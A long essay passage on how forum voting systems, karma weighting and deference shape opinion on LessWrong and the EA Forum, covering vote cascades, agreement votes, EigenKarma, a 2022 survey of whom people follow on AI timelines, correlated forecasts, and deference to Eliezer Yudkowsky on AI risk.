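Human decisions also affect the ranking. Moderators classify every new post as "Frontpage" or personal, and by default the list shows only Frontpage posts. The team also boosts posts about rationality and how the world works, a change it made when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. An alignment post therefore needs more karma than an essay on good reasoning to hold the same position, unless the reader has changed the settings.

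Moderators also *curate* about three posts a week, marking them as especially worth reading and emailing them to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers, and typically more than half opened the email. Few authors could otherwise reach 15,000 people. Curation can bring readers to a good post that had unlucky early votes, although moderators can also see a post's karma, which may influence their choice.

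The team later filled half of the default front page for logged-in users with automated recommendations. The first version raised the rate at which readers clicked on posts by 20–30%, but it did so by promoting the titles that most resembled clickbait. Votes didn't help filter these out, because people voted rarely and voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts. The team eventually required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, even though this reduced clicks. This at least brings old posts back to readers' attention, which the formula alone would never do.

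### One early strong vote

Suppose an author with 150 karma publishes a post. It starts at 3 points, and an hour later nobody else has voted. Then one reader with 25,000 karma gives it a strong upvote. With the Hacker News values for a and b, an imaginary front page would look like this:

| Post | Age | Karma | Score now | Score six hours later, if nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New post, with the strong vote | 1 hour | 13 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
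| A | 3 hours | 15 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| B | 6 hours | 30 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| C | 12 hours | 60 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| New post, without it | 1 hour | 3 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| D | 24 hours | 100 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| E | 48 hours | 200 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The strong vote moves the post from fourth of six to first, above a post with fifteen times as much karma. Six hours later it is third, but would be last without the strong vote. If the same reader had clicked once instead of holding the button, the vote would have brought the post to 5 points and raised it only to third place.

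LessWrong's constants may differ, but this does not help the unlucky post. With a lower exponent of 1.2, older posts keep more of their score, and the strong vote moves the new post from last place to first.

Without further votes, the advantage would fade. The post takes nearly five hours to fall to the score it would otherwise have had after one. But people who see it during those hours may vote on it, which adds to the total it carries forward. *Randomize HN* describes the same effect on Hacker News, where an article may be one vote short of the front page. In its made-up example, such an article has a 60% chance of getting the vote and then collecting a hundred or more, and a 40% chance of missing it and ending on 2. Experiments with randomized first votes also suggest that an early vote can affect the final total.

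A user who tried LessWrong's new voting system in 2018 noticed that people with bigger votes tended to check the site more often and sooner, so karma rose quickly at first and then tapered off. If that is still true, the largest votes arrive early, when they move a post furthest in the rankings.

In the comments on *LW Update 2018-07-01*, several users said they vote towards the score they think a post ought to have. If two comments each deserved about 10 points, one user would leave the one at 10 alone and strongly downvote the one at 18. Another user objected that this makes a vote depend on when it is cast, and that people should simply record what they think. He later leaned towards changing his mind, because a plain sum of honest votes measures quality multiplied by readership, and voting towards a target score reduces the effect of readership.

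Target voters, who vote to move a score toward what they think it should be, could undo much of the inflation caused by lucky early upvotes. Unlike voters who follow the herd, they are less likely to upvote a comment when its score is high. But their votes are hard to interpret, because a voter with the same opinion of a comment would upvote it at 5 points and downvote it at 18. It is also unclear how many people vote this way. On the news site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, too few did to bring inflated scores back down.

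### Two comments that rose to the top

By default, LessWrong generally shows the highest-scoring comments first, so early comments collect more votes because more people see them. A commenter on LessWrong's FAQ proposed ranking comments by upvotes per view since they appeared, which would give later comments a fair chance. The front page also has a Popular Comments section, which shows comments outside their threads to people who may not have read the post.

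LessWrong's system for weighting votes and ranking posts complicated an argument in November 2025 under *The problem of graceful deference*, a post by a user called Tsvi. Wei Dai, a long-standing member known for work on decision theory, wrote a critical comment, and Tsvi complained that Dai kept attacking a position Tsvi did not hold. Tsvi ended the exchange by banning Dai from commenting on Tsvi's posts. A third user defended Dai and pointed out that his comment had 31 karma from 15 votes, which suggested that other readers valued it.

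Dai replied that this might not follow. His comment had received a strong upvote early on, perhaps immediately, which put it in Popular Comments, where people might have upvoted it without the context. He thought he was probably the only person who could correct the record, because he had seen it happen.

The arithmetic supports part of this. Fifteen normal votes add up to at most 30 points, so a score of 31 means that at least one vote was strong, if the count covers every vote. If that vote was worth 10, the other fourteen averaged 1.5 points each, as one would expect from normal upvotes. Nobody can tell how many of the fourteen came from people who had read the thread, or how many would have been cast anyway. Still, Dai was arguing against evidence in his own favour, which makes his account more believable. Spotting the problem took inside knowledge, and without it the 31 points looked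 like the considered opinion of fifteen readers.

Dai also wrote the comment in the other case. In 2026 Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, published the first part of a retrospective on the field. Dai replied that Ngo had paid too little attention to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy. The reply became the highest-scoring comment and so appeared first. This frustrated Ngo, "given how little it engages with the actual content of my post". He agreed it was getting at something important, but thought Dai had left readers to work out how it affected any of his specific points.

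Another user told Ngo that this was a confused way to relate to a comment section. The user said that most comments, even friendly ones, make a related point that wasn't worth its own post, and that commenters don't have to adopt the author's whole frame but should avoid presenting an association as a refutation. Dai said that his examples were directly relevant to Ngo's praise for the clarity of the early rationalist community.

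The defence of loosely related comments seems right, but it does not fully answer the complaint, which was also about the comment's position. Comments are ranked by karma, which measures demand for them, but a reader who has time for only one will read the top comment and probably take it for the main objection to the post. In HCH, a copy that returned an interesting remark about something else would have failed to answer the question, though this also means that Hugh would never hear the remark.

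### The argument over weighted votes

Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a sister site that adopted the same voting system, have argued for years about whether some votes should count more than others. Critics worry mainly about entrenchment. They argue that people upvote what they agree with, so writers with popular views gain karma and therefore larger votes, which they then use to support views like their own. Dissenters, they say, find their comments hidden and eventually stop writing them.

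One critic gave the example of 67 users who always upvote each other and another 33 who do the same. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, the bigger group's comments would at first score twice as high. Its members would then have twice the voting power, so their next comments would score four times as high, then eight times. He added that this does not happen in practice, because voting power rises much more slowly than karma. On LessWrong, a strong vote counts for 9 from someone with 10,000 karma and 8 from someone with 5,000. If the bigger group's members had 10,000 karma each, the smaller group's had 5,000, and everyone voted strongly, the bigger group's advantage would be about 2.3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Its advantage therefore does not keep doubling, but there is still a large, fairly stable gap in voting power between veterans and newcomers.

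That gap can let a minority overrule a majority. In another user's example, three people strongly downvote a comment, with votes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, while nine others upvote it with 2 points each. The comment ends on −6, although nine of the twelve voters liked it. He proposed letting no more than a third of the votes on either side count as strong, and hiding a comment only if more people had downvoted it than upvoted it. The nine could have used strong votes too, but they had no reason to suspect that they were losing despite being the majority.

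He was more troubled by people choosing when to use strong votes than by the size of those votes. On LessWrong, a user with 100 karma who always holds down the button casts 3 points each time, more than the 2 points cast by a user with 10,000 karma who never does. Habits do vary, with one high-karma user reporting almost never using strong votes and another using them on somewhere between 5% and 25% of posts. The team preferred to rely on good faith and a slightly inconvenient button rather than police how people vote, because it thought votes should be independent judgments that nobody has to justify.

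Defenders of weighted voting argue that, without it, an influx of new people can change a site's culture before they have learned it. The EA Forum's usage grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022. Weighted votes let experienced users push bad material out of sight without waiting for a moderator. One defender looked at the posts that had gone below zero and agreed with the negative score in most cases. Weighting also limits manipulation to some extent, since two veterans can cancel the 20 points that twenty fake accounts add to a post.

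The evidence on moderation is thin, and neither of two comparisons with Reddit isolates the effect of vote weights. A sceptic noted that volunteers moderate a Reddit community about spreadsheets that is three times as active as the EA Forum. Someone replied that spreadsheet users don't have to deal with a major scandal or a critical news story. Reddit also has a community for effective altruists where all votes are equal. One user found the discussion there not great, but couldn't say whether the voting or the people were the cause.

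The strongest claim for the system is that karma identifies people with good judgment. LessWrong's FAQ describes high-karma users as people who have earned the community's respect and trust. The site's developers argued that counting how many people like a post rewards whatever is viral, tribal or inoffensive, and said they would rather reward what thoughtful people think is really good.

But users can also gain karma through volume, which one of those developers called "grinding" in *LW Update 2018-07-01*. He argued that because people hesitate to downvote, almost anyone who comments often enough will gain karma, and superficial criticism could become a reliable way to gain influence over the site. He raised the possibility of making each downvote reduce an author's voting power by two or three times as much. New users objected to harsher penalties, and others suggested letting old karma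 decay.

Even without grinding, karma measures how much someone's writing pleased earlier voters. This is good evidence of taste if those voters had good taste. If they shared a blind spot, the system gives the largest votes to people who shared it too, or at least never wrote anything that challenged it. One defender of weighting observed that the EA Forum's top accounts disagree with each other a lot, including about the forum's main funder, and proposed checking whether the highest-scoring posts match the views of the users with the most karma. This would help settle the matter, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

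HCH gives all the weight to one carefully chosen person, so it isn't an argument for equal votes. LessWrong spreads the weight over thousands of people, which is safer, but it gives the most weight to users who have been popular in the past.

### Hiding names and scores

LessWrong's early "anti-kibitzer" tool addressed a simpler distortion by hiding comments' authors and scores from readers who switched it on. These readers could form an opinion of a comment before learning who wrote it and what others thought.

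The option to hide scores and author names could protect only the people who used it. Their votes went into the same total as everyone else's, and that total still decided the order of the page, so they could tell that a comment at the top of a long thread was popular even with its score hidden. Regular readers can also often recognise a well-known author from a paragraph or two.

A later proposal for the EA Forum would have hidden a new post's score from everyone until it reached 20 points in either direction, to stop a few quick downvotes from burying the post. Because votes are weighted, the score would not be hidden for long, as two strong votes from people with 25,000 karma would reach the threshold.

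Users' reports about seeing vote counts are more about feelings than accuracy. A LessWrong developer briefly made the site show how many votes of each type a comment had received, and immediately felt bad whenever there were downvotes. Another user recalled that the old site's percentages had made them defensive and constantly on the lookout for enemies. Others strongly prefer to see their downvotes, and some try to write things that attract both upvotes and downvotes. The team settled on showing the total score and the number of votes, a compromise that spares people's feelings but makes a single ten-point vote hard to detect.

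### Agreement votes

In June 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement vote to all new comment threads, but not to posts. Readers who found a comment useful but wrong could now upvote it and also disagree with it, where before they had to decide which mattered more. Only karma affects a comment's ranking, so in principle a good argument for an unpopular conclusion can stay near the top.

Many users liked it at once. One described relief at being able to separate the two judgments, and another looked forward to finding out whether people were downvoting their comments for being wrong or for being unwelcome. There were also a fair number of complaints:

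- One commenter saw +8 karma and −9 agreement on their own comment, could not work out what this meant, and felt like never commenting again. They would have preferred a single control for whether a comment was valuable and whether it was true.
- Several people disliked having to make two decisions about every comment.
- Another feared that the button would replace written disagreement. Someone who has to explain an objection must first work out what it is, but someone who can click "disagree" may feel that they have done enough.
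- A comment often makes more than one claim, and the vote does not reveal which of them readers reject.
- One reader wanted agreement to affect the ranking, because they would rather recommend comments that they think are correct.

The last request would have undone the main benefit. One participant replied that true comments are different from comments that help people find the truth, and argued that a thread more easily becomes an echo chamber when it puts its readers' existing beliefs at the top. They conceded that a thread meant to answer a factual question may be an exception.

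Whether readers keep the two votes separate is also a factual question. One user predicted that karma would follow agreement in most cases, except for well-made unpopular arguments, banal truths and heated social disputes, and offered to bet on it. Well-made unpopular arguments are the exception that matters most for conceptual research. Ngo's thread may be a small example of the system working. He noted that some readers had voted to disagree with Dai's claim about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, yet Dai's comment stayed on top. Someone who looked at both numbers would have learned more than from karma alone.

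Agreement votes are as open to cascades as karma is, since readers can see the total before they vote.

### EigenKarma

A more radical design, EigenKarma, replaces the common score with one that depends on who is viewing the author. Volunteers in a group called Alignment Ecosystem Development built a prototype and presented it in early 2023. It gives every user a personal trust graph. Upvoting someone adds them to the user's graph and counts as a small sign of trust. Some of that trust passes to the people that person has upvoted, and from there to others.

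As a simplified example, suppose Ana has given 60% of her upvotes to Ben and 40% to Chloe. Ben has given half of his to Dmitri, and Chloe has given him a quarter of hers. Ana has never come across Dmitri, but he gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of her trust through Ben and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 through Chloe. His total is 0.40, which the system would reduce somewhat because the trust is indirect. Upvotes from people who receive none of Ana's trust would add nothing, however many there were.

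The definition is circular, like HCH's, because how much Ana trusts each person depends on how much she trusts the people who upvoted them. Standard methods of this kind shrink trust at every step, so the calculation converges to exactly one answer and avoids HCH's problem of multiple solutions.

EigenKarma's designers worried that as a community grows, its average member becomes less skilled, simpler material drives out more complex thinking, and fake votes become a problem. LessWrong deals with this by giving established users' votes more weight for everyone, whereas EigenKarma lets each reader decide whom to trust. The prototype worked through a website and a bot for the chat service Discord. A few communities tried it, including Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, and the designers offered it to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

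The first response came from a mathematician, who found the idea interesting but worried about privacy and asked whether someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see whom that person trusts. The developers confirmed that it more or less worked that way. One of them said that inferring someone's trust this way could be made difficult but not impossible, so participation would have to be voluntary and negative votes would probably have to be excluded.

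The same critic also expected more gatekeeping and polarisation. A newcomer whom nobody trusts yet cannot reach anyone, and people who trust only each other may never see outside criticism. A supporter replied that tribalism exists anyway, and that less contact between groups who despise each other may be good. That is a reasonable hope for a social network, but less contact is a serious drawback for research, because a varied membership is of little use if people read only those who think like them. EigenKarma would also build deference into the feed. Anyone who upvotes a famous researcher would see more of what that researcher likes, and might well mistake it for independent confirmation.

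Hiding scores, separating agreement from karma and personalising trust all change which votes a reader sees or how a site adds them up. Under any of these systems, a voter may have read the whole argument or only its title. A ten-point strong upvote takes about a second to cast and counts the same whether the voter spent a week checking the argument for flaws or assumed that others would check it.

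## Whom people followed on AI timelines: the 2022 survey

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, people share *AI timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level, such as doing nearly all human work. These forecasts have much the same problem as upvotes. When someone says "median 2040", listeners can't tell whether the speaker spent a year on the question or heard the number last week.

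On few subjects do people have such strong reasons to defer to others as on AI timelines. A serious forecast has to combine the price of chips, the budgets of AI companies, the rate at which algorithms improve and a guess about how much computation intelligence requires. Hardly anyone knows about all of these, and nobody finds out for years whether the forecast was right. Yet someone deciding whether to start a PhD needs a number now. One EA Forum user, only half joking, considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

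Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, published her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020. The report, better known as "biological anchors" or "bio anchors", estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using biological comparisons such as the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. Its median estimate was around 2050, and many people simply adopted that date. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, a later critique of one part of the report, lists people who defer to the report among its intended readers.

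### Ninety-one answers

In October 2022 Sam Clarke launched a survey to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines. In the accompanying post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of those who quoted timelines had formed independent impressions. People might then be treating each other's numbers as fresh evidence when those numbers all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that this would make the community overconfident, and that people who talked to each other most would converge on a date for no good reason.

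Anyone could respond, and 91 users of the two forums did. They named the people or sources to whom they deferred most, second most and third most, and could also name themselves if they relied on their own view. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, counted how often each name came up:

| How often respondents gave the answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| At least twice as often as any answer below | "Myself"; Ajeya Cotra |
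| Roughly twice as often, or more, as any answer below | Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky |
| Less often | Everyone else, including the forecasting site Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers |

Kokotajlo was known for expecting advanced AI much sooner than Cotra did, and Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy. Christiano, who devised HCH, was thus one of the people whose answers others adopted without the tree of copies that HCH involves. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

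Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report in one cluster, Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in another, and Kokotajlo in a third. By this grouping, three of the five most popular people to follow count as roughly one source.

The sample was small and self-selected, so it does not show what forum users in general believed, let alone what AI decision-makers believed. The survey also asked whom respondents deferred to but not why or how much, so its results do not distinguish someone who copied Cotra's median exactly from someone who moved slightly towards it. Clarke suspected that some of the less frequently named people were themselves deferring to Cotra or others near the top, in which case there was more deference than the counts suggest.

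The large number of people who named themselves is the hardest result to interpret, because the survey may have measured whom people claim to follow rather than whom they actually follow. Clarke had expected fewer, and wondered whether people with their own views were more eager to respond because having one is "cool". Another reader replied that anonymity would not solve this, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack a view.

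One respondent's later comment supports that suspicion. They couldn't remember whether they had answered "inside view", another name for an independent impression, but thought they would have. They wrote that they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up at least partly from the people around them. Even when they felt they had their own view, it owed a lot to Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years. They would have given both forecasts less weight if they had come across the methods for the first time.

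### What twenty opinions are worth

Shared sources reduce the amount of evidence in a set of forecasts, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's mistake says nothing about another's. If it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of their forecasts then has an error with variance

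σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent forecasters. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for experts who state probabilities, and notes that it approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two.

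| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters count as | 20 count as | 91 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 91 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that these limits tend to be "remarkably low". Conversation can lower them further. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which access to other people's predictions made a group's predictions more alike, which can make the group less accurate.

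Someone who overlooks the correlation between forecasters' errors will be too confident. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters give 70% and 80% to an event with a prior probability of 50%. If their errors are independent, Kahn's model combines the two forecasts into about 90%. If the correlation is 0.95, the second forecaster adds almost no information and the result is 76%.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI timelines, so 0.5 is only an illustration. We also can't infer ρ from how closely people agree, because it depends on whether they would be wrong together. For example, astronomers all give the same date for the next eclipse, but that is no reason to discount them.

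Deference is also less even than a single correlation suggests, because some people are copied more than others. Suppose ten of the twenty copy one forecaster, four copy a second, three copy a third, and three copy a fourth. If those four sources are equally good and independent of each other, the average of all twenty numbers is only about as accurate as the average of three independent opinions, because the most popular source gets half the weight. A listener who knew who had copied whom could average the four sources equally and get the accuracy of four.

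Bio anchors is an example of a shared mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with getting most of the difficult things right, including the huge growth in spending on computing, but concludes that its median was about twenty years too late. The error came mainly from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make computation go about 30% further each year, while later estimates put the gain at about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold, a gap that compounds to a factor of more than 200 after five years.

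Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, though her figure for it turned out to matter most. She based that figure largely on one paper about image recognition, then adjusted it towards slower progress. For an older paper covering six other areas, she relied on Christiano's summary. A survey respondent who named Cotra first and Christiano second was therefore partly counting the same judgment twice.

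Kokotajlo's cluster was not entirely separate either. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, he kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biological estimates with his own estimate of how much computation advanced AI would need. He reached very different dates, but a flaw in the shared framework would have affected both their forecasts.

People outside Open Philanthropy could defer only to the numbers it chose to publish, which may not have matched what its staff thought. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a dispute that Yudkowsky started in 2025, one participant wrote that many staff had expected advanced AI within 30 years, and that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines or higher risks than its public statements implied. Another recalled that the hosts of a private talk in 2018, both close to the funder,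 took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that saying so publicly would attract people who saw that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

### Whom the forecasters follow

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who expected much slower progress, in *AI Timelines*, a dialogue on LessWrong. The site curated the dialogue and sent it to its mailing list. The curator wrote that their gut feeling about timelines had shortened, partly through using language models, and that the change was "a lot downstream of Ajeya's and Daniel's models and outreach". The curator thought many people were in the same position, and welcomed Erdil's objections because they heard such objections much less often.

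Cotra returned to the discussion in January 2025 with much shorter timelines, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She said she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to engineers there and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They understood the conceptual arguments about as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the best systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her work. She trusted employees of AI companies less, because they seemed less rigorous about those arguments and some had a record of predicting advanced AI too early.

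In the same thread, she noted that AI agents were still useless to her for errands such as booking flights, which she had not expected. She did not know whether this was a sign that good test results would not carry over to the real world. Her intuitions leaned towards a sceptic's view, but she was largely deferring to her social circle, which thought it did not matter much.

Anyone who still followed Cotra in 2025 was therefore indirectly following Greenblatt, and would not have known it without reading that comment. Influence may also have run the other way. The review that Cotra was answering, apparently Greenblatt's, placed its author about halfway between the views that she and Kokotajlo had expressed in 2023. This may describe where Greenblatt ended up rather than how he got there, but a reader who took Cotra and Greenblatt as independent confirmation of each other would have been counting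 some of the same thinking twice.

By mid-2026 Kokotajlo was deferring to Greenblatt as well. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will be able to take over programming at the leading AI company. The forecast depends partly on how quickly AI is speeding up human programmers. Surveys of staff at Anthropic, an AI company, suggested that the extra speed from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because his co-author Eli Lifland and Greenblatt sensed that it was slower. In the simplest version of the model, programmers now work at twice their unaided speed and the threshold is twenty times, so the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. That takes 15 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one, so deferring on this one number could move the predicted date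 by half a year.

When Clarke launched the survey in 2022, one reader hoped, for amusement, that it would reveal some "deference cycles". The forecasters have since come close to forming one. Cotra defers to Greenblatt, Kokotajlo defers partly to Greenblatt and Lifland, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Cotra has since joined METR, one of the groups she was deferring to. This is probably good for the forecasters, who do their own work and can catch each other's mistakes, but worse for outsiders who see respected people giving similar dates and count each date as independent support.

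Forecasters can also overcount their own evidence. Kokotajlo estimated the date in three ways, by extrapolating programmers' speed, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident, but he had guessed the inputs to all of them. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers. The formula applies to methods as well as to people, so three methods that depend on one person's guesses may provide little more evidence than one.

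No later survey seems to have asked forum users whom they follow. The closest is a February 2026 poll of people attending an invitation-only meeting on existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Half of them gave median dates between 2031 and 2036 for AI that could do more than 90% of jobs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the answers ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differed and AI had advanced a great deal in between, so the earlier dates in the 2026 poll are to be expected. The narrow spread is harder to interpret. The evidence may have become clearer, or the guests may have relied on the same few sources. The organisers also accepted a critic's point that they had invited people with broadly similar views.

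### The case for deferring, and for saying so

Most people cannot check a timelines forecast, and those who try may do worse than by copying a good one. Cotra's record supports this, despite the twenty-year error. Bio anchors predicted in 2020 that the most expensive training runs would cost a billion dollars by 2025. According to a participant in the Open Philanthropy dispute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, expected two years later that the figure would be only $35 million by 2024 and $100 million by 2030. Anyone who followed Cotra on that question did far better than those who followed the superforecasters. She also placed third out of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI developments, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes.

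A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them that AI was about to pass some threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. Those people had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later. The dozen people had been sensible to believe him, but it would have been a mistake to count them as a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

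In HCH, Hugh also accepts answers that he has not checked, but they come from a copy who has worked on the question. If he wanted a timelines forecast, he could give one copy a whole day to study only how fast algorithms improve, the part that got the least attention in bio anchors. The survey's respondents who named Cotra had no such assurance unless they had read enough to learn which parts of her model she had researched. But Hugh's copies share his blind spots, so the effective number of independent opinions stays close to one however many copies he consults.

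*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposes that people name their source along with the number, and that listeners ask for it. Someone might say that they got 2030 by putting their own figures into the bio anchors model after half an hour's thought, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. Or they might say that they follow Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. This takes almost no effort and lets listeners count four sources as four, however many people repeat them. One commenter complained, however, that people often gave no answer when asked whom they were deferring to.

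Some forecasters go further and publish a number close to their independent impression. In a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, one gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They said they usually publish such numbers to avoid cascades, and that deferring to others would widen their range a bit and make their median somewhat later.

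Labels work less well when people defer by agreeing with an argument. Another commenter on Clarke's post described hearing that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons. Listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they were trusting the speaker, who also chose which reasons to mention. Clarke replied that accepting an argument because it is convincing does not count as deference in the forums' usage. The definition is reasonable, but it does not make people's errors independent. A reader who went through bio anchors carefully and found the 30% figure plausible could honestly report an independent impression and still have been wrong for the same reason as Cotra.

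People can't always separate their own view from the one they reach after deferring to others. The forecaster who publishes pre-deference numbers said this was hard to do fully, because their own view had come from talking to a wide range of people.

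## Deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky on strategy

People who defer about strategy, meaning which problems to work on and which plans are hopeless, usually repeat the reasons along with the conclusions, so nobody thinks to ask where the view came from, as they might with a bare number like "2040". On LessWrong, the most likely source is Eliezer Yudkowsky. He founded the site, and many of its early members learned to think about these subjects from the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also did more than anyone else to develop and spread the worry that AI might destroy humanity. Even people who disagree with him about AI often argue using concepts they learned from him.

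### Two posts from 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new strategy, "Death With Dignity", for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that Paul Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. Since survival was out of reach, people should try to die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the log odds in bits are

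log₂(p / (1−p))

Raising the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit of log odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. On this scale, a project can be well worth doing even if everyone will almost certainly die anyway.

The post's ending hinted that it was an April Fool's joke, but the rest, apart from the title, was serious. One reader took a long time to work out whether Yudkowsky meant it. The post drew more than 500 comments. Several readers decided to work on alignment themselves because they could no longer leave it to the experts. Another could not see why anyone had upvoted the post. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, and objected that "dying with dignity" was a depressing frame that would not help its author improve the odds. These reactions were about morale and more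 or less took the estimate as given.

Yudkowsky set out his arguments two months later in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. His main point was that engineers normally learn from failure, but the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone. He argued that people can practise safely only on weaker systems, and what they learn has to work the first time on a far more dangerous one. He also argued that developers could not simply agree not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

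Near the end of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it would not make anyone a core alignment researcher. That required the ability to write it unprompted, which he said apparently nobody else had done. He had noticed the problems without anyone persuading him, and he had little hope for researchers who had waited for a persuasive argument.

A researcher posting as evhub disputed this in the top comment by linking to earlier work that made many of the same points. When Yudkowsky asked for difficulties he had left out, evhub listed five off the top of his head. Yudkowsky had added that people may not realize how much of the field is "myself wearing various trenchcoats". If so, the earlier work was not entirely independent of him. He hadn't started from nothing either, and after another reader questioned the claim, he named several writers,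 including Vernor Vinge and Eric Drexler, who had shown him that the subject was important.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, replied on the EA Forum with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), most of which he wrote after "Death With Dignity" appeared. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage. He suspected that many people were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to Yudkowsky or to others who did. This could damage their mental health, lead them to neglect other risks and make the whole community look like a cult.

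His evidence that people were deferring was the reaction to "Death With Dignity". He wrote in a later comment that the post contained no significant new arguments, and that he could not imagine it having nearly as much impact under another author's name. He is probably right, but that does not make the reaction unreasonable. When a well-informed person becomes much more pessimistic, that is some evidence that things are worse, though it is hard to know how much to change one's own view in response.

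Garfinkel thought the answer should depend on Yudkowsky's record, and gave six examples. These are the first five:

| What Yudkowsky thought | Garfinkel's objection | A complication |
|---|---|---|
| In 1999, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | It did not arrive, and the prediction resembles his current one about AI | He was about 20 |
| In 2001, that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not | He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003 |
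| In 2008, that a small team with little computing power would probably have a few deep insights and build an AI that rapidly improved itself | Progress has depended on enormous amounts of computation and data | Robin Hanson, his opponent in that debate, had praised a project that became a dead end |
| In the early 2010s, that the case for AI risk was nearly conclusive | It relied on a very sudden jump in AI abilities, which many researchers later came to doubt | A strong case may not need that premise |
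| In the mid-2010s, that theorems about rational choice reveal a lot about how advanced AI will behave | They imply little or nothing about it | Garfinkel later said he might have misread this argument and might drop the example |

The sixth failure Garfinkel listed was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the others into account. This would matter more than any one of them, but it is the hardest to establish, and Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't read everything Yudkowsky had written.

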